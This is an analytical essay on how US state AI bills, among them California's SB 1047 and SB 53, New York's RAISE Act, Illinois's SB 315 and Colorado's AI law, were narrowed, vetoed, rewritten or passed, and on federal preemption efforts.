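Hawaii's conferees narrowed SB 3001 in less than a week. In California, Connecticut and Virginia, narrowing took a year or more, because a broad AI bill failed first and legislators returned with a narrower one. Colorado enacted a broad law in 2024 and cut it back two years later, before it had applied to anyone.

The broad bills failed at different stages. The legislatures in California and Virginia passed theirs, but the governors vetoed them. Connecticut's passed the Senate but never got a vote in the House.

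### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier model bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, after amending it at least six times since May, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later and signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto.

The table compares the two final texts, taken from AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024) and the bill tracker GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025, the enacted law). Both texts measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26.

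| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | Developers, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Harms in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
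| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop their models | None |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
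| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | Audits and largest fines from January 2026 | January 2026 |

The most important difference is who decides what counts as safe. SB 1047 required a written protocol that, if followed, would meet a legal duty of reasonable care. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, so a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity. The developer chooses the content, so a company that follows a weak framework has complied. Due care now appears only in the legislature's nonbinding findings, one of which states that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care."

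A less visible loss is the narrower definition of a reportable incident. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of its weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to the weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company that discovers hackers have copied its most capable model does not have to tell the state until someone is hurt. This change probably matters more than the longer reporting deadline, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among the bill's main concessions.

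SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. SB 1047 covered all of a developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though other workers keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. The percentage fines in SB 1047 applied only when a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to the public. SB 1047 set no fine for a developer that only failed to publish its protocol, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for the same failure. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

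Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain little of this. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, adds a test of company size, and also applies regardless of setting. He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the thresholds every year, while SB 53 only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

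Newsom asked for better evidence and convened a working group of experts, and Wiener and his allies based SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report. The report gave Newsom grounds for signing a frontier model bill, and the sponsors also lightened the bill's duties.

SB 53 grew as it moved through the legislature. When the Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Assembly then added the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate accepted those additions 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The narrowing is visible only in a comparison with SB 1047, a bill from an earlier legislature.

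Sponsors were still cutting provisions near the end. Earlier drafts let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, but the final text does not. The Senate's analysis for the last vote still quotes Wiener's office and the bill's co-sponsors describing that power and the reporting of incidents to the attorney general. The final text sends those reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

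### Traded away or unworkable?

Critics of SB 53 believe that its sponsors gave up the substance of SB 1047 to get the bill signed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a news story in the *San Francisco Public Press*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill and that provisions on safety and liability were traded away. Opponents of SB 1047 had called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, in which companies publish their models' weights. The American Enterprise Institute defends the lighter approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

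The critics are right that SB 53 has weaker liability provisions than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and court orders, and would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. SB 53's safety chapter provides only a fine. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty was $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Neither bill gave injured members of the public a new right to sue.

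Their complaint about safety is partly right. SB 53 has no duty of care and no ban on releasing dangerous models. But the blogger thezvi, who supported SB 1047, thought its main effect would have been to make developers create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing (*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). SB 53 requires the same of large developers. After the veto, Legal Dive reported, Wiener complained that AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers." SB 53 does bind them, although mostly to commitments they choose themselves.

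The final text of SB 1047 gives little support to the claim that its shutdown rule was infeasible. It defined a full shutdown as stopping training and any models or modified versions "controlled by" the developer, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers. Open-source developers had a better objection to the duty of care, which covered some versions that other people had modified. They could reasonably question what care they could take over copies they no longer held.

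SB 1047 would have required developers to hire auditors from January 1, 2026, and auditors to follow state regulations that the agency had until January 1, 2027 to write. The first audits could have taken place a year before the rules existed. Moving one date would have fixed this, but SB 53 left out audits altogether, so at least on this point it gave up more than a workable bill required.

The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Senate that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. This counters the objection that the law is a burden, but it also implies that the law mostly made existing practices mandatory. That still has some value, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes. Eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the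 bill anyway.

### Connecticut and Virginia: replacing the subject

Connecticut's legislators passed a bill about other things instead of a lighter version of their failed bill, SB 2. SB 2, which failed in 2024 and again in 2025, would have placed duties on companies that build or use automated systems for important decisions. The 2025 version, which IAPP (2025) calls much more expansive than Colorado's law, passed the Senate, but the session ended before the House voted.

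Connecticut's 2026 law, SB 5, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and adds rules on chatbots and the safety of young people. It also creates a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test AI products under relaxed requirements. According to Engine, legislators dropped the comprehensive model for developers and users, which had failed before. So although Connecticut can fairly be said to have passed an AI law on its third attempt, SB 5 does little for a person whom an algorithm turns down for an apartment. The sandbox is a different kind of concession because it gives companies something they want instead of removing something they dislike.

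Virginia's HB 2094 was a version of Colorado's law with fewer requirements, but the governor still vetoed it in 2025. In 2026, the state enacted HB 797, which directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether independent organizations could check AI systems against best-practice standards. HB 797 substitutes a study for regulation, and the study addresses a different question from HB 2094. Even if the commission endorses independent checks and the legislature acts on the idea, HB 2094's rules for high-risk systems will not necessarily come back.

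A study can still lead to a law that imposes duties. California's working group published its report in June 2025, and the state had SB 53 by the end of September. In Colorado, a governor's work group that started in October 2025 published a draft in March 2026, and a law based on the same approach followed in May. Legislators in both states had another reason to act. In California, Wiener already had a bill halfway through the legislature, and Colorado's original law would have taken effect if nobody changed it. Virginia's HB 797 creates no such pressure, because companies there face no new duties if legislators ignore the commission's report.

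A state can also pass a harsher bill alongside a study bill. Engine reports that in the same session as its chatbot study, Tennessee enacted SB 1493, which makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support. The study therefore didn't show that Tennessee was unwilling to regulate chatbots.

### Colorado: a delay, then a replacement

Industry pressure narrowed Colorado's SB 24-205 before it passed in 2024, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). The law required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems for decisions about people to assess the risks, disclose information and guard against discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

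In 2025, the law's original sponsor and other senators proposed lighter requirements and later deadlines, especially for small organizations. IAPP reports that they introduced this concession to industry in the last days of the regular session, which ended before a vote. Many attempts at regulation run out of time in the same way. In a special session that August, the legislature moved the start date to June 30, 2026 and left changes to the duties for later.

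Polis's work group then included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists, all of whom supported the draft it released on March 17, 2026. On May 14, amid a federal lawsuit against the 2024 law, Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced that law before it had applied to any company. The new law takes effect in January 2027, eleven months after the 2024 law was first due to start.

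SB 189 requires notice and disclosure, and drops the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. The March draft shows the approach in more detail:

- Companies would tell people before using an automated system in an important decision about them.
- Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, they would explain it and describe the data behind it.
- People could correct wrong data and ask a human to review the result.
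- Companies would keep records for three years, and would have 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could seek penalties.

The draft also covered fewer systems. It applied where a system "materially influences" a decision, which CAID considers narrower than the old law's "substantial factor" test. It also left out decisions about legal services.

This is a large cut, but the remaining provisions do more than order a study. A tenant rejected because of someone else's criminal record could use the right to see and correct the data. The new approach is much weaker against discrimination that no individual can see. If a hiring system rejects qualified older applicants slightly more often than younger ones, each applicant sees only one rejection. Impact assessments are meant to find such patterns, but companies no longer have to do them.

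Colorado also shows how delaying a law's start date can weaken it. Unlike Hawaii's July 1, 3000, both of Colorado's dates were genuine, and companies could have used the time to prepare. But a postponed law has few defenders, because nobody has benefited from it yet, while the companies that must comply have another session in which to lobby. The August 2025 delay left the law's duties unchanged, but nine months later it had let opponents and sponsors negotiate away most of the law's substance.

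### Illinois: a stronger bill that passed

Illinois is the main counterexample to the idea that only weakened AI bills pass. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows California's SB 53 in most respects but restores two requirements that SB 53 had dropped. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours (Carson, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), and large developers must pay for an outside audit every year. Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's limit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

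The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety. They may have no financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, and the fee can't depend on the findings, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. New York's RAISE Act had lost a similar audit clause during negotiations.

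#### How the bill moved

The audit requirement did not pass by the ordinary route. On February 3, 2026, a senator introduced SB 3312, the AI Safety Measures Act. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists two extended committee deadlines, a new co-sponsor in April and no votes.

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. A committee approved it 11–0, and it then sat untouched for more than a year. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text with a frontier model bill under SB 3312's title. Illinois legislators had used SB 315 as a vehicle, as Hawaii's chairs do with dormant bills.

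LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill moved quickly after that. The Senate adopted four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day, 52–5. The House passed it 110–0 on May 27, only 16 days after Edly-Allen filed the text and more than a month after the usual crossover deadline. Leaders in both chambers had extended its deadlines. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was its first sponsor in the House, and the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored it. In late April, SB 3312 had looked stalled, and SB 315 had looked like a dormant bill about loans.

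#### Why companies accepted it

Leadership support explains how quickly the bill moved, but the companies' positions probably explain much of why it included audits. OpenAI had opposed similar bills elsewhere but endorsed this one, and Anthropic supported it too. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that neither company joined the fierce tech lobby against the bill. TechNet kept objecting to the audit clause, but two of the developers that would have to pay for audits supported the bill.

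California and New York had already adopted nearly the same definitions and reporting requirements, so most of the Illinois bill required work those companies were doing anyway. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. Legislators estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the US AI market. A company that wants one set of rules for the whole country may accept an additional duty to get it.

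The audits also start late. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to develop expertise. California's SB 1047 would have given them 15 months. Three extra months can't explain why audits failed in California and passed in Illinois, so the companies' change of position is the better explanation.

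The audit clause is also milder than it sounds. Auditors check whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with low standards could pass every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the test is substantial compliance. TechNet still warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." TechNet has a point, since the law refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and AI safety auditing has little settled practice. SB 1047 would have had a state agency write binding audit rules.

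Illinois' SB 315 did not bring back SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models or its shutdown requirement. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called many of the Illinois requirements modest relative to the technology, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. SB 315 is stronger than the laws it copied but much weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. This suggests that sponsors can add a duty once the largest companies have accepted the basic framework, at least when the duty makes existing promises easier to check. One state is weak evidence, though, and the companies' private reasons are unknown.

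#### Weak bills die too

Many mild bills also fail, as California's suspense hearings showed. Since 2023, Colorado legislators have introduced three bills to use AI to detect or fight wildfires. CAID reports that all three had strong public support and threatened nobody, but died in the appropriations process because they cost money.

A narrow scope doesn't guarantee passage either. Colorado legislators tried three times in 2024 and 2025 to restrict pricing algorithms, mainly the software landlords use to set rents. Two of the bills died in the legislature and Polis vetoed the third. Each was much narrower than SB 24-205, which became law, but directly threatened the business of well-organized opponents.

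### Telling a concession from an emptied bill

A bill can keep its title and summary while losing the duties it would have imposed. Comparing how each version states who must do what, what counts as a violation, and what the consequences are can reveal the loss.

Some amendments reduce the number of people with a reason to object but keep the duty for everyone else. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. SB 53 omits this rule, which removed the cloud computing industry's reason to fight the bill. SB 53's revenue threshold did the same for smaller developers. California lost some protection both times, since a small company can train a dangerous model, but the largest developers still had to comply.

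Other amendments keep a duty's name but remove the test for violating it. SB 53 still requires incident reporting, but a stolen model no longer counts as an incident if nobody is hurt. Developers must describe in a framework how they handle catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum standard for handling it. Changes like these are usually in the definitions, which summaries tend to skip. They deserve more attention than a longer deadline or a smaller fine, which weaken a duty but don't stop it from applying.

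A study substitute is the easiest to recognize because it changes who must act. HB 2094 required action from the companies that build and use high-risk systems, while HB 797 requires it from a legislative commission.

IAPP warns that its tracker records voluntary requirements the same way as mandatory ones, so voluntary measures are harder to spot. Texas's HB 149, a broad 2025 law, protects a company from prosecution if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized risk management standard. Other bills offer similar protection to companies that carry out impact assessments. If a bill stopped requiring impact assessments and instead protected companies that did them, its tracker entry would look the same, although companies could then skip the assessment and accept the legal risk.

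A delay is more likely to be a concession that sponsors can accept if it covers one provision and has a practical reason. Illinois postponed only one duty, which requires auditors who are still scarce, and let the others begin on time. Colorado postponed its entire law without giving anyone a task to finish before the new date.

A bill can also pass with its duties and enforcement clauses intact but without the money to carry them out. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 include CalCompute, but under either bill it starts only if the legislature appropriates funds for it. California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing a draft of SB 53 would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, and reported that it could not do the work without new funding.

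Even a short deletion can matter, and some deletions strengthen a bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the last amendment to that bill, removed eight lines from the definition of a frontier developer. Those lines excluded a company that originally trained a model "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version." Read literally, they could have exempted any developer whose published model someone else had altered. The deletion closed that gap on the day the Senate voted.

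## Governors and federal pressure

Governors vetoed California's SB 1047 and Virginia's HB 2094 after their legislatures had passed them. A governor can also stop a bill earlier by threatening a veto, or sign it on condition that legislators rewrite it. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has also tried to influence state AI bills.

### Before and after passage

A veto threat works because legislative leaders have little reason to spend limited floor time on a bill the governor will reject, or to ask members for a difficult vote that achieves nothing. In 2024, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto SB 2, the state's bill on high-risk AI systems, and House leaders never called a vote. The bill's official history records that it passed the Senate and stopped, but doesn't mention the threat.

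A governor's support for a bill counts for less than opposition, which can be backed by a veto. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis supported an AI Bill of Rights, which the state Senate passed in March 2026, but he couldn't make the House vote on it. According to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), intervention in the House was going to keep the bill off the floor.

Once a bill passes, much depends on how long the governor has to decide. California's governor had 30 days after the 2026 session ended. In New York, legislators passed a frontier model bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. That gave companies and sponsors six months to bargain with her. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Hochul spent the last weeks of the year negotiating chapter amendments while she acted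 on more than 100 bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

The frontier model bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Bores first wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, get an outside review of it, protect employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators cut the outside review and the employee protections before the bill passed. Bores's office believed state labor law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section.

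The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. They had to publish a safety protocol, show state officials a nearly unredacted copy on request, and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They also had to guard against unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or an AI model's own criminal conduct.

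The June text also barred a company from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." This clause did not depend on the developer's judgment, although MultiState describes it as a ban on models that the developer judged too dangerous. The attorney general could therefore have argued in court that a company had misjudged the risk. The bill's definition of "deploy" also included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a dangerous model that the company never released to the public.

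#### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her opening proposal replaced the whole text with wording nearly identical to California's SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated this as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and talks seemed to reach a stalemate. MultiState writes that she reportedly threatened a veto if they refused. Technology lobbyists had argued for uniform rules across states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

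The two sides settled in the week of December 19, 2025, when Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that legislators would replace it. Gounardes introduced the replacement, S8828, on January 8, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The chapter amendment repealed the whole article the RAISE Act had created and put a new one in its place (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

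The table compares the text that passed, the text that replaced it and the California law that Hochul used as her model.

| Provision | Passed, June 2025 | Chapter amendment, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some smaller copies | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
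| Ban on deploying dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Reports go to | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
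| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Duties begin | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The "smaller copies" were distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger one. The June text covered a distilled model if its own computing cost more than $5 million.

The sponsors' most visible gain was the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. They also changed SB 53's wording so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk. But the final act uses SB 53's definition of an incident, which excludes stolen model weights unless someone is hurt, so the state will receive reports sooner but on fewer events. The act's main fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misses the deadline appears to face none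 of them.

The new office may matter more than the deadline because it can write regulations, including extra reporting and publication requirements, without another bill. SB 53 gives no California agency such broad power. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and pay its operating costs. These provisions were not in the June text.

Two losses affect who must comply and how the state can enforce the act. City & State points out that the revenue test could leave out AI developers that raise billions while earning little, as well as Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. MultiState thinks both tests cover the most advanced developers. That is probably true of today's leaders, but a well-funded newcomer could train a frontier model before it earned $500 million a year. It would still have to publish basic information and report incidents,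 but would not need a safety framework. The final act also omits the June text's clause letting the attorney general seek a court order, which leaves the fine as the main penalty.

Writers judged the rewrite differently depending on what they compared it with. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is fair, because the rewrite mainly removed the safety standard. A New York Law Journal (2025) article concludes that New York's law does not go substantively further than California's. Bores argued that the act had proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety." Illinois passed a bill with outside audits five months later, which supports his claim.

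New York's stricter law apparently took effect on March 19, 90 days after it was signed on December 19, and was in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement on March 27.

### A near-unanimous bill that Hochul vetoed

On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a much simpler bill that would have required generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their output "may be inaccurate." *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez proposed the bill after Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two of them.

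Hochul called the bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all." She said it would have covered artistic and expressive content not meant to be factual, and might have violated federal free-speech protections. Trade groups that represent OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had opposed it on constitutional grounds. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her about it.

The lobbying could not have been mainly about the cost of a notice. ChatGPT already displays one, and X's Grok has a warning in its terms of service, though not on the screen where users type. The film companies' interest suggests a dispute over scope, since a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for drawing cartoons or writing scripts. Exempting such tools could have resolved that objection, and Hochul had rewritten a far more complicated bill the year before. Vanel thought he and the industry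 had agreed on flexible wording, and he hopes to negotiate a compromise with Hochul's office in 2027. It is unclear why he and her office did not reach one in 2026.

A lopsided vote is weak evidence that a bill will survive, partly because voting yes carries little risk for legislators. Few members want to be on record against a warning label. Those with doubts can vote yes and leave the governor to deal with the problems, especially in New York, where legislators expect chapter amendments later. Companies that oppose a bill also do not need to win over a majority in either chamber if they can persuade the governor afterward.

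The vote margin also does little to distinguish bills that governors sign from bills they veto. Legislators vote yes on nearly everything that reaches the floor, so most bills on a governor's desk passed by wide margins. Governors have to consider things that legislators can ignore, such as whether the state will have to defend the law in court. In California's 2023–24 session, Newsom vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him. That rate is a better starting point for estimating the chance of a veto than the vote margin.

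Two-thirds of each chamber can override a New York veto, and the accuracy bill received more than enough votes for that. But Vanel spoke of working with the governor and did not mention an override, and a vote for a popular bill in June doesn't commit a member to defying the governor in December.

Governors can also act on an issue themselves while a bill is pending. Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers and made it a key part of her reelection campaign. The legislature passed a stricter moratorium, which technology companies strongly oppose. As of November 23, she had not signed or vetoed it and had until the end of the year to decide.

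### California's 2026 signings

California's legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, 2026, the last day of their session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom had until September 30 to act. He vetoed some but signed several that business groups had opposed.

SB 947, among the most contested bills, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. The state's labor federation sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, arguing that the definitions were too broad. Newsom signed it on the last possible day. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists other laws he signed that day, including limits on workplace surveillance and a requirement that gene synthesis companies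 verify their customers and check what they ship.

Newsom's decisions on children's use of chatbots followed the same pattern as his decisions on frontier models. He vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, then signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The new law requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm sue. WilmerHale found no other AI or privacy law from the session that gave individuals a new right to sue. A governor's veto one year therefore doesn't mean he will reject every strong bill on the same subject the next.

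SB 813, on independent AI assessments, also became law, although the Assembly's fiscal committee had sent it back to the Rules Committee in August. Newsom signed it along with AB 1405, on AI auditors.

The federal government favored a different approach. At the end of September, while Newsom was deciding on these bills, AI executives met President Trump in Washington to endorse industry self-regulation. Newsom's announcement mocked the White House. Hochul similarly wrote on X after signing the RAISE Act that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." Federal opposition to state AI laws can give Democratic governors a reason to sign them.

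### The December 2025 executive order

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposal by Republican senators for a moratorium on state AI laws. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its two main tools:

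- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to set up a special unit, the AI Litigation Task Force, that does nothing except challenge state AI laws.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of their grants under BEAD, a federal program to extend broadband. The threat covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for building networks.

The order also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic state laws and threatened other grants, according to the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

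An executive order can't cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has argued against each of the administration's moves. The order was instead meant to work through courts, grants and legislators' caution. A state that expects to spend years defending a law may decide not to pass it.

By late November 2026, the administration had done little to carry out the order's legal campaign. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, but the legislature replaced the law in May before any court ruled. The suits may have sped up the rewrite, but they can't have started it, because the governor's work group began in October 2025, before the order. In June the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had gone to court over a state's AI law, overlooking the Colorado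 suit, and no sign of withheld money. No state appears to have lost broadband funds since.

On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and doesn't bind the courts, so states could keep enforcing their laws until a judge agreed with the commission.

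### Preemption in Congress

Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a statute, but it has not done so. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have left in place laws on how people use or deploy AI.

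A document from Trahan's office listed state laws the draft would override, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. The frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general enforcing federal standards instead. The draft borrowed from those laws. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and used the same threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Its maximum penalty, $1 million a day, was much larger than any state's.

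A company could therefore have faced bigger fines under the draft than under the state laws it replaced. Safety groups opposed it anyway, because it would have stopped states from adding duties later. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. New York and Illinois each added duties to their frontier bills that California had left out, which gives his objection some support.

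The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes it as part of the earlier framework. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchasing.

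Federal bills stall much as state bills do. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will die.

Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. That would address Carson's main complaint, though someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. New York's act is hard to classify because its reporting deadline is shorter than California's but its fines are lower than those in the June draft.

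### Did the White House kill Utah's bill?

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of federal pressure on a single bill. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote it to require developers of frontier models to publish risk assessments and child protection plans and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill included penalties of up to $3 million and protection for whistleblowers. Republicans control Utah's legislature but not New York's, so a Republican White House could expect more influence in Utah.

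On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent lawmakers a memo with one substantive sentence. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but does not object to any provision. Officials had also privately pressed Fiefia to drop the bill. The Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told KUER (2026) that the White House had raised national security concerns, but did not explain them when asked.

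Days later, according to Utah Public Radio (2026), House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill during floor debate, which set it aside. It never received a final vote. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the bill died in the Senate, but Utah Public Radio's account is more specific, naming Snider and describing the House debate. If that account is correct, the bill left committee unanimously and then died without being voted down.

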